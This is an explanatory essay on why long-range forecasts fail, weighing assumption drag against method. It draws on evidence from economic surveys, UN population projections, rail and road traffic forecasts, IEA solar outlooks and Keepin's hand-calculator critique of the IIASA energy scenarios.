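The N term comes from reacting to noise, and the S term comes from reacting too slowly to shifts. The total is smallest when K² / (1 − K) = S / N. The table shows the results if noise is typically 1 percentage point and shifts are typically 2 points.

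| Average time between shifts | Best K | Share of the gap left three years after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.62 | 6 percent |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 26 percent |
| 100 years | 0.18 | 55 percent |

If shifts come once a century, a forecaster with the best possible K will still be using a mostly outdated assumption three years after a shift. An observer who looked only at those three years might call the forecaster stubborn. The same K would be far too low if shifts started coming every four years. It is hard to know which situation applies, because one or two past shifts are weak evidence of how often shifts occur.

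A forecaster can do better by letting K depend on the size of the surprise. If shifts come every twenty years on average and the other numbers stay the same, a figure 2 points away from a well-established level has about a 10 percent chance of reflecting a shift, while a figure 4 points away has about a 93 percent chance. This assumes that noise and shifts are both normally distributed. It therefore makes sense to mostly ignore the smaller surprise and act on the larger one at once.

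### Measuring slow revision

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, the economist William Nordhaus (1987) found a way to test for slow revision without knowing the right speed in advance. He called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Someone who expects to raise a forecast again next month should raise it now, so successive revisions of an efficient forecast should be unrelated. In the growth example, a forecaster with K at 0.2 lowers the assumption by 0.4 points and then by 0.32, and would keep lowering it if growth stayed at 1 percent. Assumption drag should produce such runs of revisions in the same direction.

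Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in fifty of fifty-one tests. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had earlier found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike making large, rapid changes. It used about 1,200 adjustments made by four major forecasters and the consensus between 1978 and 1982. The sample was large, but it covered a short period that included the second oil shock. Even a forecaster with the best K would make several revisions in the same direction after a shock like that.

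Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, went further and estimated how slow the revisions were. They published the work in its final form in 2015. Their regression is

actual value − average forecast = c + β × (average forecast − previous average forecast)

Suppose the average inflation forecast was 2 percent, and new information justifies raising it to 4 percent. If forecasters move only halfway, the average rises by 1 point to 3 percent and will probably be 1 point too low. The remaining error equals the revision, so β is 1. If they had moved all the way, the revision would not predict the error, and β would be 0. In general, β = (1 − K) / K, where K is the share of the distance they move.

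For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which implies a K of about 0.45 per quarter. One interpretation is that each forecaster takes in new information every six to seven months on average. Another is that forecasters update continuously but give new information less than half the weight they would if they could observe the economy perfectly.

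Some of their other results fit the updating rule well. Forecasters revised faster during the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, and more slowly as the economy became calmer. They also revised faster a few quarters into recessions, and with little delay after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which everyone could see were important.

However, Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who knows the best estimate will also have a positive β if changing a published number hurts their reputation. They doubted that this explained the pattern because consumers and financial markets, which have no forecasting reputation to protect, gave broadly similar results.

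Later researchers have raised more serious problems. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. For the average forecast, β was positive in 17 series. When they used individual forecasters' revisions and errors, it was negative in 14, which means that people mostly revised too much. Both results can be true if each forecaster overreacts to their own information but doesn't know what the others have seen, because the average then moves too little even though no individual underreacts. The economist Jeff Fuhrer disagrees, and finds that individuals in several surveys significantly underreact to news.

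The timing of the reaction may also vary. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) reports that survey forecasts of output overreact to shocks after a delay, which a constant, low K would not produce.

Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, question whether the regression shows slowness. Suppose forecasters expect 8 percent inflation if the central bank keeps its current policy and 3 percent if it changes course, and they correctly put the chance of a change at 30 percent. Their forecast will be 6.5 percent. If the policy happens to last several years, their forecasts will be 1.5 points too low each time, even though they made no mistake. Such errors average out in the long run, but policy shifts so rarely that fifty years of data may not be enough.

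Their estimates also vary a lot with the period. For inflation, β was 1.01 between 1970 and 2019, but from 1983 onwards it was only 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is hard to reconcile with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's finding that forecasters became slower after the early 1980s. Hajdini and Kurmann do not conclude that forecasters are fully rational, since their model fails to reproduce the ups and downs in the survey data.

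The regression can also miss assumption drag. Bordalo and colleagues report that average forecasts of the ten-year US Treasury rate in one survey were about half a percentage point too high between 1992 and 2016. They think this was probably because rates kept falling and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. Yet β for that series was −0.02, which suggests no slowness, because a steady bias affects the constant, c, and not β.

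These surveys also mostly concern the next year, and the delays they suggest last for months, while Ascher was writing about assumptions that forecasters kept for years in forecasts that covered decades. Nordhaus provides the best evidence here that slow revision extends to Ascher's subjects, because his data include energy and oil prices.

### Is the claim true by definition?

The fixed ratio of energy use to GNP was hard to class as either assumption or method. A broader objection to Ascher's claim is that choosing any method is an assumption. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* (1981) argues that all statistical forecasting assumes some stability in the data, and that forecasters tend to forget this assumption or leave it unstated. If every method consists of assumptions, then every error comes from a wrong assumption, and the claim that assumptions matter more than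 method is uninformative.

The fifteen-year example shows how the split between input error and model error depends on what counts as an input. Suppose again that a forecaster expects output to grow by 3.5 percent a year and energy use to grow just as fast, but energy use actually grows by 1 percent. This time, output grows by 2.5 percent, so energy use grows by only 0.4 percent for each percent of output growth. The forecast of energy growth is 2.5 points too high. If the link between output and energy is part of the method, 1 point of this is input error and 1.5 points are model error. If the link is an input, all 2.5 points are input error and none is model error.

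Even with the labels settled, the amount of error attributed to each source depends on which is corrected first. Correcting output first removes 1 point of the error, while correcting the link first removes 2.1 points and leaves only 0.4 for output. The problem gets much worse with many inputs and parameters, and Hendry and Mizon think it must be nearly impossible to trace a forecast failure to its exact sources.

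The objection refutes the broadest form of the claim, but a narrower version holds if the analyst decides what counts as an assumption before looking at the results. A reasonable rule is that a core assumption is something a forecaster could give to a colleague who uses a different method, such as a rate of population growth or a future oil price. The internal workings of a model are then part of the method, even when they express a belief about the world.

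With that rule, an analyst can give several methods the same assumptions and compare the results. If the first two energy forecasters each try output growth of 3.5 and 1.5 percent, changing the assumption moves the fifteen-year forecast by about 40 points on an index that starts at 100, while changing the method moves it by 5 points or less. The claim that assumptions matter more than method would be false if changing the method moved forecasts more than changing the assumptions did, or if most of the error remained after the forecasts were rerun with actual inputs.

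Such a test is fair only if the alternatives are realistic. An analyst can make assumptions look important by including a growth rate that nobody believed at the time, or make method look important by including a method that nobody would use. The safest choice is the range of assumptions and methods that forecasters actually used.

Rules for updating assumptions are hard to classify as either assumption or method. In the British productivity case, the old growth rate was a core assumption, but the remedy was a mechanical rule for replacing it, which is a method. That rule cut the error by two-thirds. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal when methods differ in how quickly they drop an outdated assumption. A contest among methods that all use the same fixed trend would not show this.

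## Track records in population, transport and energy since 1978

Since Ascher's book came out, researchers have compared many forecasts for the year 2000, and forecasts for about two hundred road and rail projects, with the actual outcomes. The results mostly support Ascher's view that assumptions matter more than method. The evidence for assumption drag is more mixed, because some of the worst errors came from assumptions that forecasters had just updated, and others were probably not honest mistakes.

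### Population forecasts for 2000

The broadest review of population forecasts is the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). It compared nine sets of forecasts, made by the United Nations, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau between 1972 and 1994, with the UN's 1998 figures for each country. The forecasts missed a country's population, in either direction, by an average of about 5 percent after five years, 9 percent after fifteen and 14 percent after twenty-five.

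Forecasts of world population were more accurate, because errors for different countries partly cancelled out. The UN's forecasts for 2000, going back to 1958, were all too high, by an average of 2.8 percent.

The worst forecast, made by the UN, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.49 billion, but the actual figure was about 6.09 billion. The error was less than 7 percent of the total, but that total included billions of people who were already alive when the UN made the forecast. The error in growth was larger. The UN had expected the population to grow by 3.2 billion between 1965 and 2000, but it grew by 2.7 billion, or 16 percent less.

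Fertility was an important reason. The UN's demographers expected the average number of children per woman to fall from 4.7 in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s. According to later estimates, it fell from 4.9 to 2.8, so they foresaw about two-thirds of the decline.

The UN prepared this forecast in 1968 but did not publish it until 1973, and whether it shows assumption drag depends on the country. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections*, traces much of the error up to 1990 to India, where the forecast had the population growing about 0.4 percentage points a year too fast from 1965 to 1980. Nobody could have detected most of that error in 1968. But in Europe and Northern America, birth rates began to drop sharply around 1965. By 1973 several years of data contradicted the forecast for those regions, but the published version still contained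 the old assumption about birth rates.

### Which assumptions did the damage

All nine sets of forecasts used the cohort-component method. The forecaster divides the population by age and sex, applies assumed rates of birth, death and migration to each group, ages each group by five years, and repeats the process.

A country's population can change only through births, deaths and migration, so the method adds almost no error. If a forecast is wrong, the starting count or one of the assumed rates must be wrong. Population forecasting therefore supports Ascher's first claim almost by definition, so asking which inputs caused the errors is more informative.

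The National Research Council estimated how much of the variation in population forecast error each input explained by itself. In five-year forecasts, the starting population explained 55 percent and fertility only 4 percent. In thirty-year forecasts, the starting population explained 12 percent and fertility 27 percent. Migration explained between 25 and 32 percent at horizons of ten years or more, and mortality never explained more than 6 percent. Forecasters did especially badly on migration. In 38 percent of the comparisons, they predicted net immigration when there was net emigration, or the reverse.

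Errors in the starting population can be very large. Nigeria's November 1991 census counted 88 million people, while demographers had expected 123 million. Any forecast based on the old estimate therefore started about 40 percent too high. The estimate was outdated, but using it was not assumption drag, because no reliable count had contradicted it before the census.

Sudden upheavals explain only part of the average error. The panel identified about two dozen countries, including Kuwait, Lebanon and Liberia, whose annual growth rate rose or fell by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next, often because of war. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others, but leaving them out lowered the overall average by only 1 or 2 points.

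### Did population forecasts improve?

The average error in country forecasts for 2000 fell from 18 percent in a 1972 forecast to 4 percent in a 1994 forecast. Most of this improvement came from the shorter horizon, so a fair test has to compare forecasts over the same number of years. The table does this for four UN forecasts, using the panel's average percentage errors across countries.

| Year of UN forecast | Error in starting population | Error after 10 years | Error after 20 years |
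|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| 1980 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| 1984 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 1994 | 1.5 | 4.1 | not yet known |

The errors fell, but the panel found only weak support for the idea that demographers had become better forecasters. Starting counts improved over the same period, which would have reduced errors even if the assumptions had stayed equally bad. The result for 1994 may also understate the error, because the panel checked it against UN figures from 1998. Those figures could contain some of the same mistakes, and the ones for 2000 were themselves a short forecast.

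Keilman's study of a longer period was more positive. It found a clear trend towards greater accuracy in the UN's forecasts between the 1950s and the late 1980s. The two findings are compatible if most of the progress came early. An older study by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, which the panel cites, found that UN forecasts made in the late 1960s had about two-thirds as much error as those made in the late 1950s.

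The UN's methods became more sophisticated over this period. By the late 1960s, computers allowed its staff to project every country by age and sex. In the 1970s they began to consider how social and economic conditions affect births and deaths, and in the 1990s better software let them try many more assumptions. It is hard to find a matching gain in accuracy after the 1960s. Keilman also reports that detailed studies of a few industrialized countries found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and better forecasts.

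An alternative to the UN's forecasting method was not clearly more accurate. In 1984, Wheeler used a simultaneous-equation model to forecast the populations of eight large developing countries. The forecasts had less upward bias than the UN's 1978 forecast, but the average size of the errors did not differ significantly at any horizon, and eight countries are too few to show which method is more accurate.

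Official population forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that assumed each country's growth rate over the previous five years would continue. In a National Research Council comparison that removed errors in the starting counts, the official forecasts had an average error of 2.4 percent after five years, compared with 2.6 percent for the rule. After twenty-five years, the average errors were 12.6 and 18.9 percent.

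This differs from the record of the US Census Bureau, whose forecasts often did worse than an assumption of no change in current rates. The difference is probably because fertility was falling in most developing countries and the demographers expected it to keep falling. A rule that continues past growth cannot account for that decline. American fertility changed direction several times, so expecting a change was less helpful. The cohort-component method may also explain some of the success, because it accounts for how many people will soon reach childbearing age.

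### Life expectancy and births

Forecasts of life expectancy show assumption drag more clearly than forecasts of total population. In 1993, Statistics Norway expected life expectancy for men to reach about 79 years in 2050. By 2018 it was already 81, and the agency's new forecast for 2050 was 87. The agency raised its forecasts almost every time it updated them between 1990 and 2018, according to *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* (Keilman 2018). If forecasters were slow to give up an assumption, we would expect a long run of revisions in one direction like this.

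Official forecasts in Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom changed much as Norway's did. Across the six countries, forecasts from the early 1970s put men's life expectancy in 2000 at 70 to 72 years, while those from the late 1990s put it at around 76.

Many of these forecasts assumed a ceiling on life expectancy. It had risen slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s, especially for men, and in some countries it had fallen, so forecasters concluded that it would soon stop rising. Deaths from heart disease then declined sharply, yet five of the six countries still used a ceiling in 1990 or later. Denmark's 1997 forecast, for example, assumed no further improvement after 2012.

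Keilman calls this assumption drag, but describes it as a tendency to rely on recent data and neglect the long-term trend, which is almost the reverse of holding on to an old assumption. Forecasters seem to have made both mistakes, first giving too much weight to the slow progress of the 1950s when it was recent, and then keeping the resulting assumption for decades.

If the agency's upward revisions continued in a straight line, its forecast of life expectancy for Norwegian men in 2050 would eventually reach 97 years. Keilman thinks the true figure will probably be closer to 97 than to 87. That estimate also extrapolates a past trend and could fail the same way the ceiling did.

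The UN's record on life expectancy is less consistent. Its forecast with a base year of 1965 gave a world average of 62.5 years for 1985–90, close to the actual 63.0. Its first forecast with a base year of 1980 gave only 60.4, despite fifteen more years of data. Forecasts for the Soviet Union were too optimistic for a long time. Life expectancy there stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 onwards, but every projection assumed it would rise.

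Births remain difficult to forecast. Fertility in Western countries fell so quickly in the 1970s that some forecasts from those years had birth rates up to 80 percent too high. *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026) tests a forecast for Norway from 2003 to 2023 that gave probabilities for a range of outcomes. The forecast's predictions of net migration were consistently worse than those of births or deaths. Predictions of births lost accuracy much faster than predictions of deaths at horizons beyond twenty years, perhaps partly because errors in births eventually lead to errors in the number of potential parents.

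Publishing a range of forecasts can make an outdated assumption less harmful, but only if the assumption varies across the range. When Keilman reviewed the UN's population forecasts in 1998, the high and low versions differed only in fertility, so they did not show what would happen if people lived longer than expected.

### Traffic on new roads and railways

Planners need traffic forecasts to decide whether to build a road or railway and how large to make it. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain, a $2 billion elevated railway, was 2.5 times the actual number of passengers. As a result, the platforms are too long for the trains and many carriages stand unused.

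Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared the traffic forecast available when the authorities decided to build with actual traffic in the first year of operation. The sample was the largest of its kind but not random. The researchers rejected 275 of the 485 projects they knew of because the data were unclear or not comparable.

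| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between actual and forecast traffic | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Share of projects off by more than 20 percent | 84% | 50% |
| Share off by more than 40 percent | 72% | 25% |
| Share off by more than 60 percent | 40% | 13% |

The rail figures leave out two German lines that attracted far more passengers than expected. With them, the average rail shortfall is 39.5 percent. Road forecasts were often inaccurate too, but the errors were more balanced. Traffic was more than 20 percent above the forecast on 28 percent of roads and more than 20 percent below it on 21 percent.

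Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the thirty years, which suggests that work on models in that time brought no visible gain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that more realistic assumptions would probably help more than better models, but their study did not test whether forecasters with better assumptions were more accurate.

American rail forecasts may have improved. In a preliminary federal study of 19 new lines, 68 percent carried less than four-fifths of the expected passengers, compared with 84 percent in the larger sample. In a study this small, that difference amounts to about three lines.

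The researchers also drew on project managers and earlier studies for explanations of the errors in 234 projects. For roads, the two most common explanations were wrong estimates of how many trips people would make and wrong assumptions about how the surrounding land would develop. Forecasters complained that their trip data were often old and incomplete. They took future land use from official plans, but what people built was often different. Both problems concern the model's inputs rather than its equations, although a manager explaining a bad forecast may prefer to blame the inputs.

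### The Danish road forecasts

The study's main evidence for assumption drag is the rise in Danish forecast errors from 3 to 55 percent between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call drag the best explanation, but it fits only part of what they report. The forecasters mistook a temporary fall in traffic for a lasting one and so gave up an old assumption too quickly, which is the opposite of drag. Forecasts that kept the growth rate of the 1960s might well have been more accurate.

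Assumption drag would occur if forecasters kept the new assumption after traffic had recovered. The published figures do not show how often this happened. If planners approved a motorway in 1980, while traffic was still depressed, and it opened in 1987, the forecast would be much too low even if forecasters had corrected their assumption as soon as traffic picked up. A forecast from the mid-1980s that still used the assumptions of the 1970s would be a clear case of drag.

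Other countries in the sample went through the same oil crises without a similar increase in errors, so the crises alone are less likely to explain the Danish increase. This difference is consistent with a mistake specific to Danish forecasters, but Danish traffic may also have fallen and recovered more sharply than traffic elsewhere.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Faster updating would have helped in the 1980s, but it would have made the original mistake worse.

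### Deliberate overstatement

For railways, Flyvbjerg and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that promoters exaggerated passenger numbers to get projects approved. They argue that honest uncertainty should produce some forecasts that are too high and some that are too low, as it did for roads. More than nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and forecasters showed no sign of learning from this over thirty years.

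Other findings also suggest that rail forecasts were skewed in favour of building. Project managers and researchers named deliberately slanted forecasts as the second most common cause of errors in rail projects, but not as a main cause for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had earlier found that promoters of rail projects also greatly underestimated costs. High passenger forecasts and low cost estimates both make a railway look like a better investment. The most commonly named cause of rail errors, wrong estimates of where people would travel, is also partly political, because forecasters often adjusted these estimates to match policies for moving people from cars to trains.

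However, errors can be one-sided without any dishonesty. Suppose ten cities make honest but imprecise forecasts for new railways, and the government pays for the three that promise the most passengers. Those three forecasts will tend to be too high. Governments also choose between road projects, and road forecasts were not too high on average, so selection probably does not explain the whole difference between rail and road. It could explain more of the difference if competition for rail funding is tougher, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe.

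If promoters do exaggerate on purpose, telling them about assumption drag will not help, since they may already know that an assumption is wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues instead propose changing the incentives by having independent reviewers check forecasts, requiring private investors to put up at least a third of the money without a government guarantee, and making forecasters share the losses when misleading forecasts lead to a shortfall.

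### Reference class forecasting

For planners who do want an accurate forecast, the same researchers recommend reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of past projects that is large enough to be informative but similar enough to the new one.
2. Find out how those projects turned out, including how much the results varied.
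3. Decide where the new project probably belongs within that range.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered the problem that this method addresses while working with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar groups had taken, and he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish the curriculum, which schools rarely used.

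A city planning a railway could use the method to correct its forecast. If its model predicts 100,000 passengers a day, and past lines carried 51 percent fewer than forecast, the corrected figure is about 49,000. Past results varied widely, so the city should expect a wide range around that number.

The method still needs a core assumption, because someone has to decide which past projects count as similar. If the city includes the two German lines, the corrected figure rises to about 60,000. The reference class can also become outdated. If rail forecasters have learned from past mistakes, halving their forecasts will make them too low. Promoters who know that a reviewer will halve their numbers might also double them first.

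When Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote their study, they had found no genuine example of the method in travel forecasting, though they were developing one for the British government. Their claim that the method was more accurate than conventional forecasting rested on psychological research and on other kinds of planning. The record of the 210 projects shows why planners need to correct their forecasts, but it does not test whether this method improves them.

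### American energy use in 2000

The US Department of Energy collected dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s that extended to 2000. When Craig and colleagues added actual energy use to the department's graph, it was at the very bottom of the range, lower than almost every forecaster had considered plausible.

The energy analyst Amory Lovins, whose work was not in the department's collection, was an exception. He argued in the 1970s that the country could follow a "soft path", using energy more efficiently and replacing fossil fuels and nuclear power with renewable sources. His scenario's figure for total energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right.

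Much of the rest of the scenario was wrong. It had energy use falling by the end of the century, when use was rising by 1.7 percent a year. It included no nuclear power and had renewables supplying 26 percent of energy in 2000, but they supplied 7 percent. Lovins was trying to show what was possible, not what was most likely. Despite these errors, the scenario assumed that the economy could grow without using energy at the old rate, and that assumption mattered most for the total.

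Other experts disagreed about the quality of this work. In a survey of almost 200 people in the energy field, those who favored nuclear power and economic growth gave Lovins's analysis an average grade of E, the lowest available, while those who favored conservation and renewables gave it an A minus. The survey suggests that experts judged a forecast partly by whether they shared its outlook, which would have made it harder for an unwelcome assumption to spread.

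Accurate price assumptions do not guarantee an accurate forecast. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed that oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 prices. Both figures were close to the actual averages for that year, but their forecast of total energy use was more than 60 percent too high.

Critics blamed the way such models handled technology. The models used past data to estimate how people responded to prices, and did not allow for the development of more efficient equipment. If core assumptions are inputs that a forecaster could give to a colleague who uses a different method, this was mainly a failure of method. Other inputs, such as economic growth, may have contributed, but the case makes it hard to blame the errors of the 1970s on assumptions alone.

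A study of forecasts by electric utilities between 1972 and 1982 found that econometric methods did no better than trend lines and judgment in any sector. A different kind of method helped in California, where officials counted the appliances people owned. They noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, and correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow because few households were left to buy their first air conditioner. An analyst who only extended past trends in electricity use would have had no reason to expect the slowdown.

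### Solar power

More recent energy forecasts have made the opposite error with solar power, underestimating its growth. The trade publication pv magazine reported on a study of every edition of the International Energy Agency's influential annual *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. The study found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, particularly solar.

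Its 2018 edition is a good example. pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) reported that the agency expected solar capacity to overtake every source of electricity except gas by 2040. By the end of 2025 solar had overtaken gas as well. The world had about 2.8 terawatts of solar capacity, more than of any other generating technology, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. (A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, and a gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.)

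*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures but hardly changed the trend that followed. Suppose yearly installations start at 100 gigawatts and grow by 25 percent a year, while a forecaster always expects them to stay at the current level. The first forecast for five years ahead is 100 gigawatts, and the outcome is 305. A year later, the forecaster raises the five-year forecast to 125, and the outcome is 381. The forecasts rise every year but remain 67 percent too low.

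This is stronger evidence of assumption drag than the Danish case. The data contradicted the same assumption year after year, the errors were in the same direction, and the agency had the figures, since it used them to update its starting point. Outside the agency, the researcher Auke Hoekstra had documented the pattern by 2020. In *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), pv magazine USA thought the agency was at last beginning to take solar seriously.

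The agency replies that its outlook explores possible futures and does not forecast the actual one. The main scenario in these comparisons assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired, which makes it a conditional projection, like the National Petroleum Council's.

That defence is fair for growth from new policies, but not for growth from cheaper panels under the old ones. The agency would have to show that policy changes explain most of the gap. Policy-makers also rely on the outlook, as pv magazine observed in 2018. The defence does not apply to the agency's separate annual renewables report, which does make forecasts.

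The latest of these forecasts are harder to judge. In October 2025 the agency lowered its outlook and predicted about 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported that the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025, then a slight slowdown, partly because of developments in China and the United States. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) put the actual figure for 2025 at 605 gigawatts, 12 percent more than the year before. The estimate was very close, but the agency published it with less than three months of the year left.

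In November 2026 the agency again forecast 3.6 terawatts, this time for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If both periods include their first and last years, each forecast averages 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025. One scenario in the *World Energy Outlook 2025* was lower, averaging about 540 gigawatts a year, close to the 2024 level (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

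These numbers resemble the old pattern of a higher starting point followed by a flat line. But it is too early to attribute them to assumption drag, because the agency gave specific reasons for a slowdown and nobody yet knows whether it will happen. If installations do level off, the critics who expected rapid growth to continue will have relied on an outdated assumption.

The agency also has to decide how to treat a new disruption. Announcing its latest outlook in *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), it said the extent of change will depend on how long the disruption lasts. After the oil crises, Danish road forecasters similarly had to guess how long the fall in traffic would last.

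## Reruns that separate bad inputs from bad models

A track record shows how far a forecast missed but not why. The National Petroleum Council's forecast for 2000 was about twice the actual figure. Its price assumption was also wrong, and the size of the miss does not show how the council's method would have done with the right price. Comparing more forecasts does not settle the matter, because if ten groups borrow the same GNP projection and all forecast too much energy use, the error could come from the projection or from a fault their models share.

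A forecast's inputs occasionally turn out to be right. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy forecast used nearly correct prices and was still more than 60 percent too high, so critics could blame the model. In other cases, an analyst can rerun the old model with the actual inputs to see how much of the error the wrong inputs caused. Suppose the forecast was 130, the outcome was 100 and the rerun gives 110. Wrong inputs then account for 20 points of the error, and the model and noise account for the other 10. If the rerun gives 128 instead, better inputs would hardly have helped.

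Full reruns are rare because forecasters seldom publish their models in enough detail and often adjust the results by judgment. Researchers have mostly relied on substitutes, such as checking how much of a model's output repeats its inputs, or estimating statistically how correct inputs would have changed the forecast.

### A world energy study and a hand calculator

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), based in Austria with members from both sides of the Cold War, published *Energy in a Finite World*. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, put the effort at over 225 person-years and the research budget at about $6.5 million, and thought both figures were too low.

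The study's most prominent results were two scenarios of world energy use up to 2030, called High and Low after their rates of economic growth. The team drew what it called robust conclusions from them, though it did not present them as forecasts. One conclusion was that nuclear power would supply about 23 percent of the world's energy in 2030. Keepin calculated that this would require completing a large reactor every four to six days for fifty years.

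The team described its method as a loop of three computer models. MEDEE-2 calculated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles. MESSAGE found the cheapest way to meet that demand. IMPACT calculated how much investment, land and labour the supply would need. These results were supposed to feed back into the growth assumptions so that the loop could repeat until everything was consistent.

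Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. He treated the loop as a black box and tried to reproduce its results from the input tables with a hand calculator. He took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given, so his test covers only supply. For oil in one region, made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia and South Africa, he proceeded as follows:

1. He sorted the region's oil by its assumed cost. The tables listed 17.5 terawatt-years at about $12 a barrel, 3.3 at about $20 and 21.4 at about $26. (A terawatt-year is the energy that a terawatt of power delivers in a year.)
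2. He used the cheapest oil first and extracted as much in each period as the tables allowed. In the High scenario, the ceiling was 0.485 terawatt-years a year in 1980 and 0.405 in 2000.
3. He kept a running total. The cheapest oil ran out shortly after 2020, and he switched to the next category.
4. He added imports, again at the highest level the tables allowed.

The published results for oil fell almost exactly on his curves. Coal was even simpler, because the models' output followed the ceiling on the region's production for the whole fifty years. That ceiling was set in the tables and rose from 0.55 terawatt-years in 1980 to 1.0 in 2015.

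For electricity, he again started with the cheapest source. The tables gave a cost of $85 per kilowatt-year for hydroelectric plants, $136 for ordinary nuclear reactors, $143 for fast breeder reactors and $152 to $154 for the main types of coal plant. He let each source grow as fast as the inputs permitted and stopped when supply met demand. The permitted growth mostly came from one formula:

capacity added this period = γ × capacity added last period + g

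The team chose γ, g and the year each technology could start. Because γ was greater than 1, the additions grew exponentially. In the High scenario, the hand calculation matched the models' results until 2010. After that, the models phased out coal plants somewhat more slowly because they included a penalty for leaving plants idle.

Key results for North America and for the poorest region, which combined South Asia with most of sub-Saharan Africa, looked much the same. Keepin checked the other regions only briefly. The journal version of his work, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), concluded that several of the IIASA study's main results were inputs that had passed through the models unchanged.

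The loop did not really run either. The team acknowledged in its technical report that the link from IMPACT back to the demand model existed only in theory. The two adjustments the team described in detail were modest. One raised gas's share of heating, and the other slowed the spread of electric heating, which lowered electricity use in 2030 by 12 percent. The cost of Middle Eastern oil stayed fixed for forty years in every scenario.

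All of this is strong evidence that the inputs determined the supply results. It doesn't establish whether the inputs were good, and Keepin deliberately did not judge most of them.

### How a 2 percent cost advantage decided the reactor type

A fast breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, so it needs much less uranium than an ordinary reactor. In the scenarios, breeders became available in 2000, at $7 more per kilowatt-year than ordinary reactors. In the High scenario for the region that included Western Europe and Japan, the cheap uranium ran out in 2005. The assumed price then jumped from $66 to $110 a kilogram, which raised the cost of ordinary nuclear electricity from $136 to $146 and made breeders $3, or about 2 percent, cheaper. From then on, the least-cost solution added breeders as fast as the growth formula allowed and phased out ordinary reactors.

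Raising the assumed cost of breeders by 2.5 percent would have removed this advantage, and so would assuming more cheap uranium. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the team had put only 1.6 percent of the region's uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7 percent, the price jump would come after 2030 and the model would include no breeders.

MESSAGE could reproduce its inputs closely and still react strongly to small changes in them because it was a linear program, which finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without breaking any limit. Suppose demand is 100, coal can supply at most 60 and gas at most 45. Coal must then supply between 55 and 60 whatever it costs, so the limits almost entirely determine the result. If both limits are 90, coal can supply anything from 10 to 90, and its supply will drop from 90 to 10 when it goes from slightly cheaper than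 gas to slightly more expensive.

The IIASA team's test of higher costs could not reveal this because it doubled the cost of every kind of electricity at once, which left the order of the costs unchanged. Demand fell by only 8 percent in that test. A 1975 IIASA report on an earlier version of the model had varied the costs separately, and one technology's share of total energy ranged from zero to more than 70 percent. The later publications did not cite that report.

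By 1982, electricity from both coal and nuclear plants cost more than twice what the scenarios assumed, and nuclear plant costs were rising faster than coal plant costs in most countries.

### The team's reply

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The team had built them to keep a huge set of numbers consistent across seven world regions, and had never meant them to predict anything. In Häfele and Rogner's view, the hard part was choosing the inputs. For coal, experts had to estimate how much each part of a region could mine, how much other regions would be willing to export and how much the ports could handle. The calculation was then indeed simple, but Keepin could do it by hand only because others had prepared the numbers.

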